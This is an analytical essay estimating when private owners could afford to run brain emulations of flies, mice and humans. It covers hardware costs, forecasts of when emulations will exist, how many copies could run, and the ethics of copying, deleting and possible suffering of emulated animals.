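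Hanson's middle estimate for the speed at which running an emulation costs as much as storing it was one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth. The figures used here put that speed much closer to real time. The bandwidth to run a mouse in real time costs five to seven times as much as the DDR5 to hold it, so the two costs are equal when the mouse runs five to seven times slower. Hanson's speeds are probably so much lower because they reflect hard disk prices, which Grace mentions and which make storage look very cheap.

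An owner has to choose among the machines on sale, so the table divides the 160 to 250 terabytes per second that a five-compartment mouse needs by each machine's bandwidth. The last row is instead for frozen synapses of the simplest kind, which take up half as much space.

| Machine | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Rough cost | Times slower than real time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 H100 chips | 132 | $1.1 million | 1.2–1.9 |
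| Seven Mac Studios with 512 GB each | 5.6 | $66,500 at 2025 prices | 28–45 |
| New two-processor server, DDR5 | 0.9 | $66,000 for memory | 180–280 |
| Used two-processor server, DDR4 | 0.4 | $28,000 for memory | 400–630 |
| Home computer with an RTX 5080 and a flash drive | 0.96 (card), 0.007 (drive) | $3,000 | about 250 |

The home computer would take about four minutes to simulate one second of a mouse's brain activity. The neurons' changing values take up only 5.6 gigabytes and fit on the card, while the 1.8 terabytes of synapses stay on the drive. Reading the synapses takes about as long as delivering the spikes and updating the neurons, and the card can do its work while the drive is reading.

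At this speed, an hour of a mouse's life takes ten days to simulate, and a two-year lifespan would take five centuries. This is fast enough to see how the mouse reacts to a smell or a sudden noise. But flash is suitable only for frozen weights, so an emulation that learns needs DDR5 or something faster, and about twice as much memory.

By the same calculation, $1 million might already pay for the hardware to run a human brain emulation very slowly. The synapses would need 1,360 terabytes of flash, which costs about $270,000 at 20 cents per gigabyte. Two hundred RTX 5080 cards, for $360,000, could hold and update 86 billion simple neurons, and the remaining money would have to cover the computers and network that connect them. This hardware would run the brain 550 to 700 times slower than real time.

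Communication between the machines would probably make the emulation run around 3,000 times slower than real time. Each year, the owner would then get about three hours of simulated life, and the cards alone would use over $100,000 of electricity. Nobody has built such a system, even for a mouse, and unexpected bottlenecks could make it slower still.

### Renting

Renting the 44 GPUs needed to emulate a mouse costs $88 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour, the low end of 2025 prices. An early mouse emulation on these GPUs would probably run 3 to 10 times slower than real time, so $2,000 would pay for two to eight hours of emulated mouse time and $20,000 would pay for one to three days.

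A macaque would cost about $5,200 an hour to rent. A human would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, depending on how much pruning and lower precision reduce the memory it needs and whether the emulation can learn. The human emulation would run 10 to 50 times slower than real time, so $1 million would buy between 15 minutes and five hours of the emulated person's life.

In Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, 41 forecasters give a combined estimate of $5,306 for an hour of subjective time when the first human emulation exists, with a range from about $90 to $236,000. Renting enough chips to hold a human brain costs about $68,000 an hour today. Even if those chips could run the brain in real time, the rent would have to fall 13-fold to match the forecast, which would take 16 to 21 years at the recent rate of decline in memory prices. The forecast is plausible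 for an emulation in the late 2040s, but only if programmers have largely solved the communication problem by then.

### Will the hardware or the emulation come first?

A private owner has to wait for whichever comes later, the file or affordable hardware.

In Sandberg's 2014 model, the date depends on progress in hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Each random scenario has a level of detail, a budget, a path for computer prices and a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. The time needed to turn a scan into a working model varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg considered this the hardest part to predict.

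The dates vary widely around the median of 2064. A quarter of the successful scenarios produce a human emulation by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080, but only 2.4 percent do so before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers stop improving before they are good enough for a human emulation.

Hardware is the last technology to be ready in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. These shares depend heavily on the price data. With economist William Nordhaus's older dataset, neuroscience comes last in 51 percent of cases and hardware in 32 percent, and the median date moves to 2059. With plain exponential price trends, hardware is nearly always last, and the middle half of the dates runs from 2101 to 2129.

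Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. It also leaves out memory, so it probably understates how often hardware would be the last requirement met for a real-time emulation. But he acknowledged that a project could finish earlier if it accepted a slow emulation.

When individuals could afford an emulation depends more on which technology arrives last than on the median forecast. If hardware comes last, the first emulation runs on a machine that costs between $1 million and $1 billion, and most individuals have to wait decades longer. Animal emulations would give plenty of warning in the meantime. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will have been getting cheaper while scientists worked on the missing piece, so individuals may be able to afford the hardware as soon as somebody releases an emulation.

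Published timelines disagree about when that day will come:

| Source | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schons | 2030s, or up to 10 years later | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Igarashi (simulation only) | about 2034 | later than 2044 |
| Sandberg | no estimate | 2064 (middle half 2053–2080) |
| *What are memories made of?* | 2065 (2045–2095) | 2125 (2075–2200) |

Neuroscientists gave the most distant dates. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, they gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody would have emulated each species. The table shows the median answers. Respondents had to choose from a list that jumps from 2095 to 2125, so the human date is approximate. They did not expect anyone to emulate even a worm until about 2045.

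Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* extrapolates progress in supercomputers, connectomics, cell-type classification and neural recording. Its estimate is much earlier, partly because simulating a brain's individual cells is an easier target than full emulation. It also gives the only date here for a monkey, about 2044 for the marmoset, whose brain is far smaller than a macaque's.

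Schons's estimate depends on somebody first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. Work on mapping the mouse brain has begun. A programme that the US National Institutes of Health started in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Recording the neurons' activity is harder, and Schons wrote in an earlier guide that robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not happen until late this century, if at all. The 2030s are realistic only if modellers can manage without such recordings.

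If Schons is right about the mouse, the first mouse emulation would become available at about the same time as $20,000 could buy enough memory to hold it. If the neuroscientists are right, hardware will hardly matter. By 2065 a hobbyist with $20,000 could probably run the first mouse emulation in real time as soon as it came out, and by 2125 a similar budget would probably be enough to hold a human emulation. The only case in which $1 million would clearly be too little for real time is a human emulation in the 2040s or 2050s.

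### Which assumptions matter most?

The table ranks the assumptions by how far each moves the date when a $1 million budget could run a human emulation. It uses decade times of 16 years for memory and 21 for bandwidth, except where the decade time is the assumption being varied. The effects overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
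| When the first human emulation exists | late 2040s or 2125 | about 75 years |
| Level of detail, in real time | level 5 instead of five compartments | 63 years later |
| Budget | $2,000 instead of $1 million | 43 years later (slow), 57 (real time) |
| Speed | real time instead of slow running from DDR5 | about 30 years later |
| Memory per synapse | a fifth as much, or ten times as much | 11 years earlier to 16 later |
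| Decade time for bandwidth | 17 or 25 years | about 20 years |
| Communication between chips | fivefold loss of speed | 15 years later |
| Memory shortage | permanent instead of temporary | 13 years later |
| Synapse count | 1,000 trillion instead of 170 trillion | 12 years later |
| Decade time for memory | 14 or 18.5 years | 8 years |
| Firing rate, in real time | four spikes per second instead of one | 4–8 years later |

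The two largest uncertainties are how soon scientists can make an emulation and how much biological detail it needs. Better price forecasts would not reduce either. The next two are budget and speed, which the buyer controls. Pooling money with others or accepting a slow emulation can bring the date forward by decades.

The synapse count matters more for a mouse than for a human on the same budget. The higher of the two mouse estimates is three to ten times the one used here, and using it would delay every memory-limited date for the mouse by 7 to 16 years. A complete map of one mouse brain, which anyone who wants to emulate a mouse needs anyway, would settle which estimate is right.

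## How many copies could individuals run, and what would that mean for the emulated?

Copying an emulation file costs next to nothing, so the number of copies an owner can run depends on hardware. It is the smallest of three ratios:

*copies = min (arithmetic ÷ arithmetic per copy, memory ÷ memory per copy, bandwidth ÷ bandwidth per copy)*

On today's private budgets, the fly brain is the only one that individuals could run in large numbers. Even so, a single RTX 5090 graphics card cannot run one fly with five-compartment neurons in real time using a clock-driven program. The program has to read 8 terabytes per second for each fly, and the card can move only 1.8. The card does have enough arithmetic for 23 flies and enough memory for 40, since it performs 105 trillion operations per second and has 32 gigabytes of memory, while each fly needs 4.5 trillion operations per second and 0.8 gigabytes.

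An event-driven program needs so much less arithmetic that the card could do enough for over 200 flies. Only 40 still fit in memory, and the bandwidth is enough for only about 7, mainly because the program reads and rewrites every compartment 10,000 times per second. If the neurons are simple and store three values each, the bandwidth is enough for 27 to 41 flies, about as many as fit in memory. A $1,799 RTX 5080 could run 15 to 20 of these simpler flies. $1 million worth of these cards could run 8,000 to 11,000, though the computers to house them would cost a good deal extra.

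Ten times as many copies need ten times the hardware, so an owner who can just afford to run one mouse emulation must wait for hardware prices to fall tenfold to run ten, and a hundredfold to run a hundred. Each tenfold fall takes 14 to 18.5 years if memory is the limit, and 17 to 25 years if bandwidth is. The table uses the same price assumptions as the dates for a first mouse, and assumes five-compartment neurons, frozen weights and separate synapses for each copy.

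| Budget and speed | 1 mouse | 10 mice | 100 mice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000, slow | 2030–2036 | 2040–2055 | 2054–2073 |
| $20,000, real time | 2046–2061 | 2063–2086 | 2080 or later |
| $1 million, slow | now | now | 2030–2042 |
| $1 million, real time | now | 2035–2044 | 2051–2069 |

At current prices, $1 million buys enough DDR5 memory for 15 mouse emulations, down from 100 at 2025 prices. The same budget would cover ten slow human emulations between about 2056 and 2077.

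These dates leave out electricity, which could become the larger expense. At the efficiency of a 2023 graphics card, emulating one mouse in real time would draw about 16 kilowatts, which costs $25,000 a year at American household rates. A hundred mice would use $2.5 million of electricity a year, so a club with a $1 million budget could buy the machine but not afford to keep it running. Chips will presumably become more efficient by the 2050s, but they would have to improve a great deal for the club to afford the electricity.

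### Copies that share a connectome

Ten copies of a mouse with frozen weights have the same wiring and synapse strengths, and experience changes neither. The program can therefore store these once for all ten copies. Each copy needs separate memory only for its brain's current state, such as the voltage of each neuron and the amount of transmitter left at each synapse.

In the detailed scenario, each synapse takes 16 bytes. Copies of the same brain can share the eight bytes that hold the synapse's strength and the address of the receiving neuron. The other eight hold two values that change as each copy runs, the remaining transmitter and the fraction that the next spike will release, so every copy needs its own. With sharing, ten copies of a mouse would need about 19 terabytes instead of 35, and a 32-gigabyte card would hold 77 copies of a fly instead of 40.

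Programmers could probably save much more memory. The two running values depend only on when the sending neuron fired and on a few constants, so if all of a neuron's outgoing synapses have the same constants, the program can store one pair of values per neuron. Each additional mouse would then take up only about 6 gigabytes, and a hundred mice would fit in 2.4 terabytes, less than one mouse takes up in the usual format. Real neurons often have different kinds of synapses onto different kinds of cells, so a program might need several pairs per neuron, but these would still take up a small fraction of the original memory.

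Sharing does little to reduce bandwidth, because each copy has its own neurons to update and they spike at different times from those of the other copies. A hundred mice held in one machine's memory would each run about a hundred times slower than a single mouse running there alone. This could suit an owner who wants to compare many slow copies, but it does not make running many mice in real time much cheaper.

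Copies that learn start to differ as soon as their synapses change, so each needs its own synaptic strengths and the extra values used for learning, about 7 terabytes per mouse. They could still share the addresses until they grew new connections, which would save an eighth of the space. A program could also store only each copy's changes from the original, but that would save less as the copies gained experience. It is therefore cheapest to run many copies if they cannot form lasting memories.

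### One fast copy or two at normal speed?

An emulation's subjective time is the amount of brain time it has lived through. One copy running at double speed for a year gets two years of subjective time, the same total as two copies running at normal speed for a year.

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated people who run at many different speeds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites the book for the claim that cost rises almost in proportion to speed, up to speeds well above human. In Gizmodo's account of Hanson's scenario, very cheap emulations might run at a thousandth of human speed, and ones costing a billion times more might run at a million times human speed.

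Near real time, running one mouse emulation at double speed costs a similar amount to running two at normal speed. One mouse at double speed needs the bandwidth of roughly 330 to 520 RTX 5080 cards. Two at normal speed need 440 to 520 cards, because the machine also has to hold a second set of synapses. If the two copies share a connectome, the costs are almost equal.

Below real time, the proportion no longer holds. Two mice at half speed need about 440 cards for their memory, while one mouse at normal speed gets the same total subjective time from 220 to 260 cards. An owner who wants the most subjective time should run few copies at the highest speed their memory allows before adding more.

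At high speeds, communication between chips limits how fast an emulation can run. The 2026 estimate that 20,000 chips could run a human emulation at about five times real speed was too optimistic. At that speed, each time step has to finish in 20 microseconds. Just reading and rewriting the neurons' values that fast would take more than 110,000 chips, and the chips would also have to exchange spikes fast enough to keep up. At a hundred times real speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross a network and return.

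Shulman and Bostrom conclude that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, because processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. That may be right for minds designed to suit computers, but it is doubtful for a human brain emulation spread over tens of thousands of chips, since the largest human-scale simulations have run 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Emulations of small brains can run faster because they need few chips or only one. Intel's Loihi 2 chips ran one experiment on the fly model about 18 times faster than real time.

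Running one copy faster also gives the emulation a different life than running more copies. In one calendar year, a copy that can learn gains two years of continuous memories if it runs at double speed, while two copies at normal speed gain one year each. If the weights are frozen, there is hardly any difference, because no lasting memories form either way.

### What an hour of subjective time costs

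The next table shows the estimated cost of one subjective hour of emulation run in real time. The cost includes the November 2026 price of RTX 5080 cards, spread over five years of continuous use, and electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The fly emulation uses simple neurons, and the mammal emulations use five compartments per neuron.

| Brain | Cards, per hour | Electricity, per hour | Total, per hour |
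| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | $0.002–0.003 | $0.0007 | about $0.003 |
| Mouse | $9–11 | $3 | $12–14 |
| Macaque | $550–800 | $180 | $730–980 |
| Human | $7,400–10,500 | $2,300 | $9,700–12,800 |

The mammal cost figures are minimums, because they assume communication causes no slowdown and leave out servers, cables and cooling. A dollar buys roughly two weeks of emulated life for a fly, four or five minutes for a mouse, and less than half a second for a human.

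### How many emulations could the world's hardware hold?

One estimate puts the world's AI hardware at the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips by the end of 2026. If a human emulation needs 20,000 of them, all of that hardware could hold 2,000 emulated people, and 1 percent of it could hold 20. This assumes makers can compress the emulation, since 20,000 chips have 1,600 terabytes of memory and the detailed scenario needs 2,700. The table instead uses the uncompressed memory requirements.

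| Brain | Chips per emulation | Frozen weights | Able to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 0.01 | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| Mouse | 44 | 910,000 | 450,000 |
| Macaque | 2,600 | 15,000 | 7,700 |
| Human | 34,000 | 1,200 | 590 |

Estimates in H100-equivalents usually compare chips by their speed at AI arithmetic, so the actual amount of memory could be somewhat larger or smaller. Most of the mammal emulations would also run well below real time. If they ran 10 to 50 times slower, 1,200 emulated people would together have as much subjective time as 24 to 120 living people.

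Private owners have much less hardware, most of it in graphics cards. Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million cards for personal computers in the third quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). They shipped 12.5 million in the second quarter, up 10% from the first, which implies about 11.4 million in the first (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). I-Connect007 reports 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, which brings the year's total to about 46.5 million. If the average card has 12 gigabytes of memory, these cards have about 560,000 terabytes in total, enough for 160,000 mouse emulations or 200 human ones.

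Those cards are scattered among millions of homes and businesses, and an internet connection is far too slow to join them into one brain, so only emulations that fit in a single computer count towards the private stock. Peddie expects 193 million cards to be in use in 2030. At 8 gigabytes each, they could hold 1.9 billion flies in fast memory, but no single card could hold a mouse. A home computer with a good card can run a frozen mouse from a flash drive, about 250 times slower than real time. If 1 percent of the cards were in computers set up this way, they would run 1.9 million mice, which together would get only as much subjective time as 7,700 living mice.

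### Comparison with laboratory mice

In *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, Carbone (2021) estimated that American laboratories use 111.5 million mice and rats a year. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes mice and rats, so no official count exists. Carbone obtained figures from 16 large institutions, where mice and rats made up 99.3 percent of the mammals, and applied that share to the 780,070 animals that laboratories nationwide had to report. If mice and rats undergo painful procedures as often as the reported species do, about 44.5 million undergo them each year.

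Speaking of Research's *#FactCheckNeeded* (2021), from a group that defends animal research, disputes the method and its assumptions. The total is sensitive to the 99.3 percent share, since the same calculation with 97 percent would give only 25 million. *Fracture Healing Research*, a review of alternatives to animal experiments, quotes a much lower total of 11 to 23 million animals, including mice and rats, and reports that the European Union used about 6 million mice in 2017. Faunalytics' *How Many Animals Are Used In Research?* cites a worldwide figure of 190 million animals of all species.

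The laboratory figures are for animals used per year, while the hardware estimates are for emulations running at once. If a laboratory mouse or rat lives for six months on average, American laboratories house between 5 and 56 million at any time. All the world's AI hardware could hold 910,000 emulated mice. Running 3 to 10 times slower than real time, they would get as much subjective time as 90,000 to 300,000 living mice. Measured in hours of life, that is at most about 6 percent of the total for mice and rats in American laboratories.

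Counting individuals gives the opposite result, because an experimenter can start an emulated mouse, test it for one subjective hour, delete it and start again from the same file. The same hardware could complete 0.8 to 2.7 billion such runs a year, far more than the number of mice laboratories use. A single machine emulating one mouse in real time could complete 8,760. Whether each run counts as a new animal or as another hour in the same animal's life therefore matters more than the number of chips.

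### What cheap copying means for the emulated

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain. He proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge). Under this rule, an experiment that would be wrong on a living mouse would also be wrong on an emulated one.

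Sandberg also gives a reason that does not depend on what the emulation feels. Quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one's. This argument gives little guidance about the number of copies, because the person's impulse may be no worse if a program repeats the pinch on a thousand mice, even though that would be much worse than pinching one if the mice can suffer.

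The principle of analogy applies to every copy, but cost barely limits how many short runs an owner can make. Emulated animals would also lack protection. Sandberg quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that the first conscious machines would have no representatives on any ethics committee. A hobbyist at home would have no committee to consult. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. These might work better than real ones because a program can block chosen receptors without a drug's side effects, but someone would first have to find out which parts of the brain produce the suffering.

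Deletion is a harder problem. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal dies if identical copies of it remain. Shulman and Bostrom also find it unclear whether an exact copy is a new individual or a second instance of the same one. They worry that owners would constantly erase outdated minds to make room for better ones, giving huge numbers of mature minds very short lives. Each of those deaths would matter a great deal if dying young is a serious loss for a being that could have lived much longer.

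An owner who needs the hardware can save a copy's current state instead of deleting it, and storage costs little. The state of a frozen mouse whose synapses store one pair of running values per neuron takes up about 6 gigabytes, or roughly a dollar of flash storage. Saving the changed synapse strengths of a mouse that has learned would take about 0.9 terabytes, which costs less than $200. It is debatable whether storing a mind that nobody ever restarts is better than deleting it, but a saved mind can still be restarted.

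Keeping a copy running is far more expensive. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's example of an emulated person who develops a serious mental illness. If doctors are not allowed to end the life of a living person in that condition, they are not allowed to switch off the emulation either, and society could end up with many emulated "patients". At today's prices, running one emulated human patient in real time would cost about $10,000 an hour.

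Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds in general, including ones unlike any animal. They argue that such minds could derive far more well-being from the same resources than humans can, partly because they could reproduce quickly, live on few resources and run fast. They write that if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, that would be a strong argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce.

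Human brain emulations, however, currently cost far more to run than a person costs to support. Someone who lives on $40,000 a year spends less than $5 an hour, while an hour of emulation costs at least 2,000 times as much. If the cost of emulation falls tenfold every 17 to 25 years, as the price of bandwidth might, the two will not be equal before the 2080s. The argument applies sooner to minds that need much less hardware than an emulation.

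Shulman and Bostrom also discuss limits on reproduction. If people could copy themselves at will, governments would probably require anyone who made a copy to set aside enough money for its needs, or would issue a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules could be acceptable for digital minds. The original might also have to share one vote with its copies. Requiring a deposit would suit private owners of emulations well, because making a copy would then take money beyond the cost of the hardware.

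*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate super-beneficiaries with large populations of ordinary minds. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that is better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. A large population of ordinary minds could outweigh humanity without containing one. The distinction matters if one thinks that many small claims cannot be added together. It matters less for suffering caused by copying, because a thousand ordinary mice in pain are bad enough.

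Cost also affects which animals deserve the most attention. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, very small minds will have the most welfare per dollar. By the estimates above, emulating a mouse for an hour costs about as much as emulating a fly for 4,000 hours. Unless an hour matters over 4,000 times more to a mouse than to a fly, a dollar spent on flies affects more welfare, for better or worse. Flies are also the only animals that private owners could already emulate in large numbers.

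### Reasons for doubt

This matters much less if emulations are not conscious. The main argument that they would be conscious rests on a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, so if consciousness faded along the way, the person would still insist that nothing was different. Many philosophers find that too strange to believe and conclude that consciousness would survive the replacement. Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* questions this reasoning.

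A narrower objection concerns present-day computers. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, but argues that a computer might implement it in the wrong way. The parts that play each role may need a certain integrity, which current hardware and software might not give them. In a brain emulation, for example, one processor updates millions of neurons in turn, and those neurons exist only as numbers in memory. Shiller concludes that present computer designs are unsuitable for building unambiguously conscious systems, though they might still produce systems whose status is unclear.

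Consciousness might also require emulating more detail inside each neuron. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson responds to a philosophical paper by noting that discussions of emulation have always allowed for this, and that more detail would simply delay the technology. It would also reduce the number of copies an individual could run. At the roadmap's level 5, $1 million would not buy even one real-time mouse emulation until between 2070 and 2091.

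Shiller argues that even if few people want emulated mice, those few could run many. Time, money and space limit how many animals a pet hoarder can keep, but a computer can look after digital minds without the owner's attention. Computing still costs money, a caveat he credits to Carl Shulman, and by the figures here that limits the number of mammals. A hoarder with $1 million could run two mice in real time today, but thousands of flies.

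Early files may also remain scarce. Schons expects a mouse or human emulation to require an enormous investment, and whoever funds one may prefer to sell access and keep the file private. A mouse file would be hard to keep private because, at 2.8 terabytes, it fits on one drive and takes about six hours to send over a gigabit connection. A human file of 2,000 terabytes would take six months to send, so its owners would have a much better chance of noticing a theft.

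Emulated animals could also replace living ones. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, describes an emulation as the ideal laboratory animal, though he adds that an experiment too painful for a living animal may be too painful for its emulation. Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* reports a hope that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. That would spare the real animals but could increase total suffering.

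Suppose researchers replace each living mouse with *n* emulated runs, and the probability that emulations can suffer is *p*. If they can, assume each run is as painful as the experiment would have been for the living mouse. Replacement then reduces expected suffering only if *n × p* is less than 1. One run per mouse meets this condition whenever *p* is below 100 percent, but a hundred runs meet it only if *p* is below 1 percent, unless the researchers also use virtual painkillers.
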